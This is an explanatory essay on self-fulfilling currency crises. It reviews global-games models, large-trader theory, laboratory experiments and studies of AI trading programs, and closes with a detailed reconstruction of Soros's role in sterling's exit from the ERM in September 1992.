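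Such a small error can have a large effect because traders have to consider what other traders might believe. A trader who reads 0.20 knows the true figure is at least 0.15, so the peg is in no danger of falling by itself. But another trader may have a reading as low as 0.10, and that trader can't rule out a third with a reading of zero, who thinks the peg may already be lost. Everyone can therefore know that a peg is viable without everyone knowing that everyone knows it. Morris and Shin thought this explained why unimportant news sometimes seems to set off a crisis. They suggested that rumours of political trouble in Chiapas, Mexico, could have helped cause the 1994 peso crisis even if no investor thought the rumours revealed anything about the economy.

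### Moving the threshold

If Morris and Shin are right, a peg at 0.7 will stand and a peg at 0.5 will fall whatever anyone predicts, so nobody can choose the outcome just by announcing it. In earlier models, traders could use sunspots, which are irrelevant public events, to time a joint attack. Heinemann and Illing (2000) proved in *Speculative Attacks* that sunspots make no difference where private errors leave only one equilibrium. A forecast that traders knew contained no information would also be a sunspot, so it would make no difference either.

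But the threshold also depends on things people can change, most obviously the cost of attacking. If the central bank raises interest rates so that *t* goes from 0.4 to 0.5, the threshold drops from 0.6 to 0.5, and a peg at 0.55 that would have fallen now stands. The effect is weaker when there is more to win. If a successful attack brings in 2 instead of 1, the threshold is 1 − *t*/2, and the same rise in costs lowers it by only 0.05. Morris and Shin similarly concluded that a proposed small tax on currency trading would, in their model, do least to prevent attacks when a collapse would be most drastic.

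The threshold also depends on how much money traders can move. If they have 20% more to sell, a smaller share of them can break the peg, and the threshold rises to 1.2 × (1 − *t*), or 0.72 when *t* is 0.4. Morris and Shin thought that this effect would disappear when traders had very precise information, so limits on moving money would then be of little use. But Heinemann and Illing report that Heinemann later corrected a faulty expression in Morris and Shin's paper and showed that the number of attackers needed affects the chance of an attack even when traders see the fundamentals fairly clearly. In the simplified version, the size of traders' errors does not change the effect.

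Information is harder for a government to use against an attack. Heinemann and Illing found that, for one common type of error in traders' private estimates of the fundamentals, a more open government suffers fewer attacks because those estimates are more precise. Secrecy can bring on an attack when the fundamentals are so good that even a successful attack wouldn't cover its costs. Their model assumes that the reward for success shrinks as the fundamentals improve. In the simplified version the reward is always 1, and the threshold is 0.6 however large the errors are.

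All of these methods work only near the threshold. Someone who lowers the cost of attacking from 0.4 to 0.3 can bring down a peg with fundamentals at 0.65 but not one at 0.8, and he may not know which he is facing. He needs to know a lot about a peg's fundamentals to tell whether a small push will break it, so this kind of influence still depends on some foresight.

### Whether market prices bring the choice back

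In Morris and Shin's model, traders have only their private readings. Real traders can also watch prices, which are visible to everyone and reflect what other traders know. In *Self-Fulfilling Currency Crises* (2005), Hellwig, Mukherji and Tsyvinski built a model in which the interest rate rises when traders abandon the currency, whereas Morris and Shin kept it fixed.

Each trader chooses between a dollar and a domestic bond. The dollar earns 1 if the central bank devalues and 0 if it doesn't, while the bond earns the interest rate *r* either way. A trader should therefore buy the dollar if she thinks the chance of devaluation is greater than *r*. A rise in *r* makes the bond more attractive, but traders may also take it as a sign that a devaluation is coming, which makes the dollar more attractive. If the second effect is stronger, a higher rate leads traders to sell bonds. The market can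 then settle at a low rate, with most traders holding bonds, or at a high rate, with most holding dollars.

Whether more than one outcome is possible depends on why the central bank gives up the peg. If it gives up because it can't tolerate high interest rates, Hellwig and colleagues find more than one equilibrium almost regardless of how much traders can learn from the rate. If it gives up because it loses reserves, they find more than one equilibrium only when the supply of bonds responds strongly enough to the interest rate or random shocks to that supply are small enough. When the supply doesn't respond at all, or the shocks are large, Morris and Shin's single outcome returns. Hellwig and colleagues also discuss a paper by George-Marios Angeletos and Iván Werning, in which traders watch the price of a related asset in a separate market. There too, more than one outcome is possible if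 traders' private information is precise enough, because traders can then learn a great deal from the price about what the others know.

So a unique equilibrium requires not only small private errors but also that traders lack a good public signal or are little affected by it. Krugman agrees that Britain's problem in 1992 was a trade-off between interest rates, unemployment and the exchange rate, with no sharp limit on reserves. Hellwig and colleagues find multiple equilibria most easily for pegs of this kind. Their result shows that belief could have decided sterling's outcome, though it doesn't show how to change that belief.

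### Krugman's doubts

Krugman accepted in 1996 that a self-fulfilling attack was possible, but he doubted that the crises of the 1990s were good examples. In the newer models, fundamentals stayed roughly constant. In practice they often worsen predictably, for instance because inflation makes the currency steadily more overvalued, the unemployed run through their savings, debts pile up, or an election approaches. If traders know that the government will eventually give up, they can reason backwards from that point, as in the 1979 model. The attack then tends to come soon after it becomes possible, so the peg spends little time in the fragile zone.

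He also warned against concluding that belief broke Britain's peg in September 1992 just because the peg might well have survived if nobody had attacked. The same is true of any peg in the 1979 model on the day it breaks. To show that belief made the difference, one would have to show that a similar attack would have succeeded several months earlier, which would mean the peg had been in the fragile zone all that time.

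Morris and Shin thought that this condition had been met. They wrote that, by most accounts, the European pegs had been ripe for attack for at least two years before their crisis, and Mexico's for perhaps a year. Krugman expected such judgements about attacks that never took place to be very hard to settle. Danielsson challenges the self-fulfilling view further by noting that most attacks come after fundamentals have deteriorated. This is compatible with a fragile zone, since a peg has to weaken before it enters one, but it suggests that belief rarely brings down a strong currency.

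Before many crises, interest rates gave little sign that traders expected a devaluation, and some economists have cited this as evidence that the crises were self-fulfilling. Ickes finds this unconvincing, because traders who thought a self-fulfilling attack was possible should have demanded higher interest for the risk, just as they should have if they saw the fundamentals getting worse. Calm markets before a crisis are therefore a puzzle for both theories.

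### Currency attacks in the laboratory

Experimenters can set the fundamentals themselves, which avoids the difficulty of judging them after the event. In *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels put people in groups of 15 and had them choose repeatedly between a safe option and an attack. The safe option paid 20 or 50 points. The attack paid an amount between 10 and 90, drawn anew for each decision, if enough of the group chose it, and nothing otherwise. An attack with a larger payoff took fewer people to succeed, so a large amount represented a weak currency. In some sessions everyone saw the exact amount, and in others each person saw a private figure that could be off by up to 10.

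The sessions with exact public figures were about as predictable as those with private figures, though they should have been much less predictable if the number of equilibria were what mattered. In both kinds of session, people settled on cutoffs, attacking when the amount was high enough, and the differences between the two were small. With private figures, the cutoffs were closer to the one Morris and Shin's theory predicts. With public figures, people attacked somewhat more readily than the theory predicts, which brought them closer to the outcome that paid the group best. When the experimenters changed the payoffs, behaviour moved in the direction the theory predicts.

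Teachers have seen something similar with less careful methods. *Economic Classroom Experiments/Currency Attack*, a guide to running the game with groups of seven students, describes two versions in which "everyone attacks" and "nobody attacks" are both equilibria. Students almost always all attack in the version that pays less for not attacking, and almost always all refrain in the other.

In both settings, incentives predicted the outcome well even when theory allowed more than one outcome. That gives someone who can change the costs an advantage over someone who can only make a prediction. But the players had equal stakes, and nobody tried to persuade the others to attack.

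## What one large trader adds to an attack

A hedge fund, which invests for wealthy clients and often bets with borrowed money, can sell far more of a currency than most other traders. If one trader controlled all the money available for attacking a peg, that trader wouldn't have to guess what anyone else would do. In Obstfeld's game with reserves of 10, two separate traders might both hold, but someone who controlled both accounts would sell and make a profit of 3.

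*Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) extends Morris and Shin's model to a market in which one large trader holds a share λ of the total selling power. The rest belongs to many small traders, none of whom can affect the outcome alone. The fundamentals are now the share of selling power, rather than of traders, that an attack needs to break the peg. As before, the threshold without a large trader is 0.6 when the cost of attacking, *t*, is 0.4.

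Corsetti and colleagues varied how accurate the large trader's private information about the fundamentals was relative to the other traders', and whether those traders saw him trade before they decided. This separated the effect of his size from the effects of his information and his visibility.

### Size and information

When everyone trades at once, the small traders can't see what the large trader does. In that case, if he has half the selling power and a much more accurate reading than theirs, the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.8.

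Suppose the small traders' readings can be off by up to 0.05 in either direction, and they attack when their reading is below 0.81. A trader who reads exactly 0.81 thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the true figure is below 0.8, which is just enough to cover the cost of attacking. If the true figure is 0.8, the small traders' readings run from 0.75 to 0.85, and the 60% who read below 0.81 attack. They bring 0.3 of the total selling power. The large trader can tell that the peg is just weak enough to break, so he adds his 0.5, which brings the total to the 0.8 needed to break it. In general, the threshold is λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *t*).

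The large trader has less effect if his errors are much bigger than everyone else's. When the fundamentals are at the threshold, there is a 0.6 chance that he attacks, for the same reason that six tenths of the small traders attacked in the last example. The small traders cannot break such a peg without him. Each of them therefore attacks only if she thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that the fundamentals are below the threshold, since two thirds of 0.6 is 0.4. At the threshold, only a third of them attack. They add about 0.17 to his 0.5, so the threshold is about 0.67.

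A trader with a tenth of the selling power matters much less. He raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.64 if he is well informed, but leaves it at 0.6 if he is badly informed. In the second case, the small traders hold back slightly because they can't rely on him, which cancels out the 0.1 he can add. At this cost of attacking, a badly informed trader makes no difference until he controls more than 0.4 of the selling power.

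Few traders are likely to be that large. *Speculative Attacks: A Laboratory Study in Continuous Time* (Cheung and Friedman, 2008) cites a 1998 Federal Reserve Bank of New York report in which the five biggest trading firms together had 31% of the market. Market share is not the same as money available for an attack, but the figure suggests that a share of 0.1 is more realistic than 0.5.

All of these thresholds are calculated for the case where everyone's errors are very small. In that case, Corsetti and colleagues proved that better information for the large trader always raises the threshold. Making him slightly larger may leave the threshold unchanged or even lower it slightly, though never below its level without him. With bigger errors, the results are less clear. A large trader may misread the fundamentals and stay out, which can save a weak peg that a crowd of small traders would have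 broken.

### Being seen to move first

Corsetti and colleagues then let traders attack at either of two dates. Waiting costs nothing, and an attack can't be reversed. Small traders wait, because none of them can influence the rest and they may learn something from what the large trader does. The large trader moves first because the others will see his move and it can influence them.

The table gives the level of fundamentals below which the peg falls when *t* is 0.4.

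| The large trader | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden, much worse informed | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Hidden, much better informed | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Seen first, much worse informed | 0.64 if he attacks, 0.54 if he doesn't | 0.80 if he attacks, 0.30 if he doesn't |
| Seen first, much better informed | 1 if he attacks, 0 if he doesn't | 1 if he attacks, 0 if he doesn't |

When a badly informed trader attacks in public, the others learn little about the peg, but they know he has joined in. If he has half the selling power, that alone raises the threshold from 0.67 to 0.80.

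When a much better informed trader attacks in public, the small traders ignore their own readings and copy him. Anywhere in the fragile zone, the peg then breaks if and only if he attacks. His size makes no difference, because the others supply the selling power. In practice, he attacks whenever he thinks the peg can be broken, since he profits only if it breaks. A peg at 0.9, which would have been safe from small traders alone, therefore falls.

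A visible position can persuade people where talk may not, because the trader loses money if the peg holds. In this model he attacks only if he thinks the chance of success is at least 0.4, so his selling reveals something about his reading. Someone who merely says the peg will break loses nothing if it holds, and someone who has already bet against the currency gains by persuading others to sell, whatever he believes. Selling also carries out part of the attack, while someone who only announces that he will sell can change his mind. The model exaggerates this advantage by making attacks irreversible. A real trader could reveal a large short position and then quietly buy the currency back.

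The small traders in the model also know exactly how accurate the large trader's reading is. Real traders have to rely on his reputation. *The Role of Large Players in Currency Crises* (Corsetti, Pesenti and Roubini, 2002) treats reputation as a source of influence alongside size and the ability to signal. An undeserved reputation might work just as well. If everyone copies the large trader, every attack he starts in the fragile zone succeeds, so he will look well informed even if he knew only that the peg was in the zone. He would be exposed only if he attacked a peg too strong for all the traders together. He would still need some foresight to avoid those pegs, but much less than his record would suggest.

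### Reasons to hide, wait or defend the peg

The results depend on the large trader wanting the peg to break, and whether he does depends on what he already owns. Corsetti and colleagues give the example of an American pension fund whose shares in the country would lose value in dollars if the currency fell. The fund might join an attack that looked likely to succeed, but it would prefer no attack, and its presence would make one less likely.

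He may also prefer to stay hidden. If other traders notice him selling, the price may move against him before he has finished, so he can do better by building the position secretly and revealing it afterwards. Even then, a trader who has borrowed heavily to buy assets that are hard to sell may want to keep his position secret.

In the model, disclosing his position gives a large trader most of his influence. This complicates the case for mandatory disclosure, which regulators called for after the financial turmoil of 1998. Part of their reasoning was that funds would take smaller risks if they had to reveal them. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the trader would have revealed his position anyway.

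Li and Milne (2014) found in *The role of a large trader in a dynamic currency attack model* that a large trader with precise information tends to be among the last to attack rather than the first. His presence can still bring the collapse forward, because small traders attack sooner when they know he is there. If his information is poor, he may attack before or after them, and may delay the collapse.

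### Large traders in the laboratory

*Experimental Analysis on the Role of A Large Speculator in Currency Crises* (Arikawa, Suzuki-Löffelholz and Taketa, 2005) tested the effect of size alone at Waseda University in Tokyo. Its 70 participants, mostly economics students, played one session in groups of ten, with one unit each to sell, and another in groups of five, where one player had six units and the other four had one each, so the total was always ten. Each player saw a private estimate of the currency's weakness, which could be off by up to 10. Players then chose simultaneously between a guaranteed 1,000 points and an attack that paid 3,000 if it succeeded. The large trader's information was no better than anyone else's.

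The small traders attacked more readily when a large trader was present. On a scale where higher figures meant a weaker currency, the estimates imply that they became more likely than not to attack at about 52, compared with about 58 when all the traders were equal. The large trader attacked from about 48. These results agree with the theory, though a pilot by the same team a month earlier, *A Preliminary Experiment on the Role of A Large Speculator* (2005), had supported it only partially.

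The effect depended on the order of the sessions. It was about 8 points for people who played without a large trader first, and about 3 for people who played with one first. The published version, *Experimental analysis on the role of a large speculator in currency crises* (Taketa, Suzuki-Löffelholz and Arikawa, 2009), concludes that a large trader's arrival affects the chance of a successful attack more than his departure does. But the 2005 paper suggests that people took more risks in the second session because they had won some money in the first. That would make the 8-point figure too high and the 3-point figure too low, and the true figure would probably be somewhere in between.

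Cheung and Friedman ran an experiment in which players could switch between attacking and holding at any moment during a 90-second period, while the peg gradually weakened. Players earned points steadily while they held, earned nothing while they attacked, and got a bonus if they were attacking when the peg broke. In some periods, one player had three or five times the weight of the others. Including this large player cut the time to a successful attack by almost 30%, though the estimate was significant only at the 10% level. Raising the large player's weight from three to five made no detectable difference, and neither did letting only that player see how strong the peg was.

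The experiment gives little evidence that visibility greatly magnifies a large trader's influence. In the sessions that included large traders, showing everyone the total selling cut the time to success by about 36%. Showing it when a large trader was present cut the time by about 42%, far less than the two effects added together. But players saw only the total, so they could recognise the large trader only by a sudden jump in it.

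Cheung and Friedman also report that large players attacked later than others. After an ordinary player joined, the attack needed on average about 5.3 more ordinary players to succeed, compared with 3.7 after a large player joined. However, these figures include the new attacker's own weight. A player with a weight of three would leave the attack two players closer to success than an ordinary player joining at the same moment. The measured gap is only about 1.6, so it does not show that large players waited longer.

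### Hedge funds in the Asian crisis

In July 1997, as a currency crisis spread through South-East Asia, the Malaysian prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, publicly blamed Soros and other speculators. In a 1998 study of events in Asia up to late 1997, the International Monetary Fund concluded that hedge funds had not played a significant role in the early turbulence and had followed other investors rather than led them. The Financial Stability Forum, a body of financial authorities, reported in 2000 on the turmoil of 1998 in six economies, including Hong Kong, Malaysia and Australia. Its study group could not agree on whether large traders had destabilised these markets, but it found circumstantial evidence of aggressive trading and thought that they had played a material role in some of the crises.

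The studies differ partly because they covered different periods, so both could be right. A fund that attacked after the others may still have done harm. In Li and Milne's model, a large trader can speed up a collapse even when he attacks last, because other traders expect him to join.

Statistical studies have not settled the matter. According to Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, the economists Wei and Kim found in 1997 that large traders' positions helped predict how much exchange rates later fluctuated, but found no consistent evidence that the traders bet successfully. Corsetti, Pesenti and Roubini got the same result with a larger sample that included more crises. If large traders could regularly choose where a currency went, they should have profited more consistently. But these studies include ordinary trading in currencies that nobody could have pushed into a crisis, which may hide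 a few profitable attacks. Corsetti, Pesenti and Roubini also stress that many kinds of investor, large and small, contributed to the crises of the 1990s, and that most of the countries involved already had worsening economies.

### Could many machine traders act as one?

Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues suggest thinking of their large trader as a coalition of small traders who pool their money and information. Trading programs might behave like such a coalition without any agreement between their owners, if similar training led them to the same decisions.

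In *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, Yang (2024) simulated a version of this with two programs that used Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error learning method. Each program estimated what attacking and holding would earn. It usually chose the action with the higher estimate, sometimes chose at random to explore, and adjusted the estimate after each result. The programs started with no information about the game or each other, couldn't communicate, and stored nothing from previous rounds except their estimates. Yang ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions.

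Attacking cost 18, and a successful attack paid an amount that represented the pressure on the peg. When that amount was between 0 and 100, an attack succeeded only if both programs joined in. When it stayed the same throughout a session, both programs almost always learned to attack if it was well above 36, and rarely did if it was below 36. At 36, attacking breaks even for a trader who thinks the other is equally likely to attack or hold. People are much more cautious. Yang cites an experiment with a similar game in which both players attacked only 12% of the time.

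The two programs still did not act as one large trader. Someone who controlled both would attack whenever the payoff was above 18, because the attack would be certain to succeed and the payoff would exceed the cost. When the payoff was between 18 and 36, the programs usually passed up profits that a single trader would have taken. Their behaviour also depended on the training settings. When they adjusted their estimates ten times faster, the cutoff rose to about 40, and when they stopped exploring very early, they hardly ever attacked.

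Yang also ran sessions in which the payoff changed every round and each program saw a private signal of it. When the signals were inaccurate, the programs attacked more readily than people do in comparable experiments, but less readily than theory predicts. With accurate signals, they sometimes attacked so readily that they could expect to lose money. More accurate signals still made them more cautious overall, so Yang recommends better information as a way to prevent crises. The two programs could practise against each other for many thousands of rounds. No one can do that with a real peg, though firms could train their programs in simulated markets.

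Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, approach the question through theory, without data on real trading programs. In their model, investors decide whether to run from a financial system or stay, and a crisis follows if the share who run exceeds the system's strength. Staying costs *c* and pays *b* if there is no crisis. Some investors are AI systems, which always manage to get out when they run, while humans are slower and succeed only with probability *p*. If μ is the share of AI investors, the system fails when its strength is below

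(*c*/*b*) × [(1 − μ)*p* + μ].

Suppose *c*/*b* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.6. With only human investors, the threshold is 0.30. If half the investors are AI systems, it rises to 0.40. This happens even if the AI systems don't behave alike, because staying becomes riskier for everyone else when more investors can get out in time.

Danielsson and Uthemann also expect AI systems to read the fundamentals more accurately. Greater accuracy leaves the threshold unchanged but makes runs more complete, because fewer investors misread the situation and do the opposite of the rest.

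Their argument about shared information is closer to the idea of a single large trader. AI systems often use similar data, methods and designs, so they may make the same errors. By contrast, the coalition that Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues had in mind combines its members' independent readings, and so knows more than any one member. A thousand programs with the same flawed reading have no more information than one. They would have a large trader's size without his better information, which is the weakest combination in the model. They would also lack his reason to move first, unless each program took account of its influence on the others.

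Unlike a single trader, each program in a group of similar programs still has to guess what the others will do. Morris and Shin's unique outcome depended on traders having different private errors. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that if investors rely mostly on shared information, more than one outcome becomes possible again, and investors' expectations of each other determine which one happens. They warn that even a small, coordinated piece of misinformation could then set off a run. Yang's simulations give this some support, because the programs sometimes learned to base their attacks on a signal unrelated to the peg. Whoever controlled such a signal could influence when the programs attacked without trading.

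## Soros and sterling, September 1992

On 16 September 1992, known in Britain as Black Wednesday, the British government gave up sterling's peg to the German mark. George Soros's funds reportedly made about $1 billion from the pound's fall. The Bank of England's records and the recollections of Soros's colleagues suggest that he had a smaller part in the collapse than popular accounts claim when they credit him with breaking the Bank. If those accounts are right, he made his own prediction come true on a very large scale.

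### A peg that hurt to defend

The Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM), which members of the European Economic Community set up in 1979, kept participating currencies within bands around agreed exchange rates. Central banks had to intervene when a currency reached the edge of its band. The economist Alexis Stenfors, writing for the University of Portsmouth, explains that Britain joined in October 1990 at DM2.95 to the pound, with a band of 6% on either side. That put sterling's floor just under DM2.78.

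Britain was entering a recession and needed lower interest rates, but Germany was raising its own. As part of reunification in 1990, the German government let East Germans exchange their marks for West German marks one for one, which added to inflation. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, responded by raising rates. According to *The pound my part in its downfall* by Balsbaugh, who worked on Morgan Stanley's London trading desk at the time, they reached a record 9.75%. Investors could earn that rate in marks, so Britain had to keep its own rates high to stop them from selling pounds.

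Many British mortgages had floating rates, so a rise in interest rates soon increased voters' mortgage payments. Ministers, not the Bank of England, set interest rates, and the Conservatives had made home ownership a central promise. Naef argues from the Bank's archives in *Britain's Last Currency Crisis* that the government had joined the ERM to reduce inflation and was never willing to make the country suffer much to stay in.

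Treasury officials warned the chancellor in a 1985 submission, well before Britain joined the ERM, that "intervention would be of very limited use" if sterling came under pressure there (quoted in OMFIF, *Treasury documents reveal warnings on UK exchange rate mishaps*, 2023).

By the summer of 1992 several other currencies were in trouble too. In June Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which set out the route to a single European currency, and France was due to vote on it on 20 September. Eichengreen and Naef's *Imported or Home Grown?* (2022) adds that the dollar was falling against the mark, which put more strain on other European currencies.

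### How the bet grew

Stanley Druckenmiller ran Quantum, Soros's main fund, day to day. He described the trade in a 2015 talk, which an internet user called bluechoochoo posted as *text transcription of Stanley Druckenmiller talk at Lost Tree Club* (2015). In August 1992 his housing analyst told him that high interest rates were pushing Britain into recession. Druckenmiller reasoned that two economies moving in opposite directions could not keep their currencies tied together, and he shorted $1.5 billion of sterling. According to the Taipei Times (2010), Scott Bessent, who also worked for Soros, later insisted that the idea was Druckenmiller's and that Soros's contribution was to push him into a gigantic position.

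The team also had good information about the Bundesbank. On 8 September its president, Helmut Schlesinger, met Soros on the sidelines of a central bankers' meeting in Basel. Naef reports that the conversation convinced Soros that the pound and the Italian lira would soon fall. In *On Working with George Soros, and Breaking the British Pound*, Druckenmiller's deputy, Johnson, recalls that a consultant with German contacts told the team the Bundesbank would not cut rates to rescue Britain.

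Italy devalued the lira by 7% on Sunday 13 September, and the Bundesbank cut interest rates slightly. On the Tuesday, after the London market had closed, Schlesinger told reporters from *Handelsblatt* and the *Wall Street Journal* that a wider realignment would have worked better, and that he could not rule out more pressure on exchange rates. *Handelsblatt* sent a summary to the news agencies before the Bundesbank had approved it, and by 8 p.m. traders were reading it.

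Schlesinger later wrote that his remark had been general and not aimed especially at the pound. Soros's side remembered something much blunter. Jaffe and Machan (1992), in the *Forbes* article *How the market overwhelmed the central banks*, report that Soros read that the Bundesbank would not do everything it could to defend sterling, and took this as a "clarion call for everyone to get out". Druckenmiller said 23 years later that Schlesinger had published an editorial in the *Financial Times* that more or less called the pound "crap".

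Druckenmiller says he went to Soros at four that afternoon and proposed selling another $5.5 billion, which would have put the whole fund into the trade. Soros winced and told him to bet twice the fund instead. They started selling that night. Accounts of how much they sold differ widely.

| Account | Capital behind the bet | Short position in sterling |
|---|---|---|
| Druckenmiller | $7 billion | $1.5 billion in August; a target of $15 billion, which they did not reach |
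| Johnson | $5 billion (implied) | $15 billion as a starting target |
| Jaffe and Machan | $3.3 billion in Quantum, plus smaller funds | About $7 billion |
| Soros | Not given | Almost $10 billion |

Soros's own figure comes second-hand, from a quotation on the Australian website Boss Hunting. ForexLive's *Trading inspiration go for the jugular* (2014) also gives $10 billion and attributes the story to the journalist Sebastian Mallaby. The *Forbes* figure matches the position Druckenmiller says he first proposed. Some of the disagreement probably comes from confusing what the team planned to sell with what it actually sold.

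The timing of the increase matters more for the question of influence. Boss Hunting puts it on the morning of 15 September, before Schlesinger's remarks came out. Druckenmiller says it came after them, which fits the Bank's records better, since 8 p.m. in London was 3 p.m. in New York, an hour before he says he saw Soros. If he is right, Soros placed most of his bet in response to remarks that every other trader could also read.

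### The sixteenth of September

Sterling fell below its floor in overnight trading. The Bank of England usually bought pounds in secret, but that morning it bought them openly to show that it was defending the rate. By 9 a.m. it had spent over £1 billion, about 8% of what it would spend that day. It also paid for purchases of £100 million by the Bundesbank and £50 million by the Bank of France. Neither bank told the press that it was buying on Britain's behalf. The purchases were meant to look like foreign confidence in the pound.

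These measures did not work for long, and at 11 a.m. the government raised interest rates from 10% to 12%. The Bank normally announced changes at 9.45, so traders could see that ministers had hesitated. At 2.15 p.m. the government announced a further rise to 15%, to take effect the next day. The announcement slowed the selling but did not raise sterling above its floor. Five extra percentage points of annual interest cost someone borrowing pounds only about 0.014% of the loan per day, which was trivial to anyone expecting sterling to fall 15% within the week.

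As long as Britain stayed in the ERM, the Bank had to keep buying pounds at the floor. It advised the government to leave during the day, but ministers were still consulting other governments, and France did not want the system suspended just before its referendum. The Bank told other central banks at 4 p.m. that Britain was leaving, and the chancellor, Norman Lamont, announced it to the public at 7.30. The delay gave speculators several more hours to sell pounds at a price few of them expected to last.

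The Bank of England spent about $22 billion of its reserves in a day. The Herald's *John Major's government hid cost of Black Wednesday* puts the Bank's foreign currency sales for August and September at almost $40 billion. Over the following weeks the pound fell from above $2 to below $1.50. Soros puts the devaluation at 15% in Fortune's *Soros Predicts Brexit Would Cause “Precipitous” Plunge for Pound* (2016).

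### What Soros made and what Britain lost

Soros has never confirmed the exact profit, according to The New York Review of Books, which says British newspapers put it at $1.1 billion. Jaffe and Machan give $1.5 billion, but that covers all the funds' positions for the month, including British shares, German and French bonds, and marks. Stenfors gives £1 billion, which was worth considerably more than $1 billion. The profit alone is not enough to work out the size of the bet, because a 10% fall, the *Forbes* figure, would yield $1 billion on a $10 billion position, and a 15% fall would yield about the same on $7 billion.

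Britain lost far less than it spent, because the Bank received pounds in exchange and lost only what those pounds later lost in value. HM Treasury's *The cost of Black Wednesday reconsidered*, released in 2005, estimates the loss at £3.3 billion under the most sensible assumptions, measured at February 1994. Central Banking's *Cost of UK's fight to stay in ERM* converts this to $4.9 billion and explains that officials compared the actual reserves with what they would have been worth if the Bank had never intervened. Another minute, HM Treasury's *The cost of intervention* (2005), gives $4.19 billion for the period from August 1992 to April 1993.

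Press figures vary more. The £4 billion in The Independent's *Britain's exit from ERM on Black Wednesday cost £4bn* may be the sum of the £3.3 billion and the £800 million of reserves lost between April and September, which Central Banking's *Treasury papers reveal Black Wednesday losses* lists separately. The Spectator (1994) claimed that the Bank lost 15 times Soros's $1 billion, which is about three times the Treasury's estimate. The Independent reports that Lamont objected to calculating a cost at all, because swapping one currency for another is not a cost. The swap itself was not a cost, but the Bank made it at a price that collapsed hours later.

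### How much of the selling was his

If Soros sold $10 billion of sterling to the Bank on 16 September, he accounted for about 45% of the pounds it bought that day. If he sold $7 billion, the *Forbes* figure, his share was about a third. Both shares are upper limits, because he had sold $1.5 billion in August and began selling the rest the night before, when other buyers may have taken some of it. $10 billion is a quarter of the $40 billion that the Bank sold over two months.

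These are large shares for one fund. But the model of Corsetti and colleagues depends on a trader's share of all the money available for an attack, and the government gave up before the sellers ran out of money. Soros's share of that larger total must have been smaller, perhaps much smaller.

Many others were also selling. Jaffe and Machan estimate that Bruce Kovner's funds made $300 million from the month's turmoil and Paul Tudor Jones's $250 million, while seven large American banks together earned over $800 million more than usual from currency trading in the quarter. The banks could see what was happening without Soros, because they handled the orders when companies and investment funds began selling weak currencies to protect themselves. They could estimate from these orders how much the central banks would have to spend, and then sold on their own account.

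Some traders copied Soros. Balsbaugh, who helped finance Soros's bet, says his desk "watched Soros like hawks" and followed his trades. Other hedge funds sold pounds alongside Quantum, often just ahead of it. Corsetti and colleagues expect other traders to follow when they can see a large trader attack a currency. However, the trades Balsbaugh describes copying were mostly in bonds and interest-rate futures, which put no direct pressure on the Bank's reserves. The funds that sold ahead of Quantum seem to have reached the same conclusion themselves, or at least guessed what it would do.

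The odds gave everyone a reason to sell sterling. Johnson told Soros that a devaluation would bring a gain of 18% to 20%, while a failed attack would lose about 1.25%, so the bet was worth making if the chance of success was more than about 1 in 16. In the simplified version of Morris and Shin's model, this amounts to an attack costing about 0.06, so small traders alone would break any peg with fundamentals below about 0.94. A well-informed large trader with a tenth of the selling power, attacking unseen, would raise that threshold by less than 0.01. Even if everyone saw him and copied him, he could raise it to at most 1, so he could add very little to what small traders would do without him.

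The model does not explain why such a cheap bet failed to attract sellers much earlier. Perhaps most traders had expected a stronger defence. Schlesinger's remarks would have changed their minds, because the Bundesbank could create marks without limit and was the one institution that could easily have saved the pound. He was telling traders how little help Britain could expect, as well as what others might do. After the crisis the governor of the Bank of England, Robin Leigh-Pemberton, complained to Schlesinger that the Bundesbank had bought pounds only on the Bank of England's account.

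Naef thinks the interview most likely caused the crisis. His index of pressure combines the fall in a currency, its interest-rate gap with Germany, and the central bank's intervention. For sterling it stood at 0.9 on Friday 11 September, 1.5 on Monday, 2.5 on Tuesday and 49.7 on Wednesday. He found no written record of any other event in the few hours when the pressure surged. Druckenmiller, however, describes one. Soros's team began selling during those hours, and its sales may have helped push sterling through the floor overnight. But on his account he was selling because of the remarks, so the sales passed on a shock that the interview had started.

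Soros played down his part. *Dealer's short way to a billion* (Amoore, 1992) quotes him as saying, "If I didn't do it, someone else would have done." He blamed the British government and the Bundesbank. He had an obvious interest in saying so, since British officials were blaming him, but the other sellers' profits and the odds they faced make his claim plausible. Without him the peg might have lasted a few hours longer, or conceivably until the French vote.

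### Doomed, or only fragile?

It is unclear whether sterling would have survived if nobody had attacked. Jaffe and Machan wrote that the speculators had "bet on the inevitable", and there is a fair case for this, because sterling was overvalued, German interest rates were high, and the government would not accept the cost of matching them. Lamont, in an article for ConservativeHome (2012), says that seven other governments used up nearly all their reserves and had to devalue or float when Britain did, which points to a cause in the system as a whole. He blames German reunification.

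Eichengreen's *The EMS Crisis in Retrospect* adds some statistical evidence that economic weakness mattered. He found that models built from the later Mexican and Asian crises, which use economic warning signs to predict crises, identified the European ones surprisingly well after the fact. The warning signs should have been of little use if beliefs alone had determined which countries had crises. But the result doesn't settle how much beliefs mattered, because even in a self-fulfilling crisis a peg has to weaken before it enters the fragile zone.

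The case for fragility rests largely on how calm sterling was. The Bank's dealers wrote on 8 September that it was "uncomfortable but not under great pressure", and two days later they still saw plenty of buyers. To estimate what would have happened without Schlesinger's interview, Naef deleted the figures for pressure on sterling after 15 September. He then used a statistical model to forecast the next twelve days from interest rates, the dollar's rate against the mark, and pressure on France, Italy, Portugal and Spain. The model predicted substantial pressure, but far less than sterling came under. He concludes that nothing other than the interview seems likely to have driven Britain out at that point.

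This conclusion goes further than the model supports. The model was trained on data from the earlier months of 1992, when sterling had not suffered a run, so it could hardly have forecast one. The index also rises when a government raises interest rates or spends reserves, so the 49.7 partly measures how hard Britain defended the pound. The forecast covers less than two weeks, so it is some evidence that sterling could have got through September, but little evidence about the following spring.

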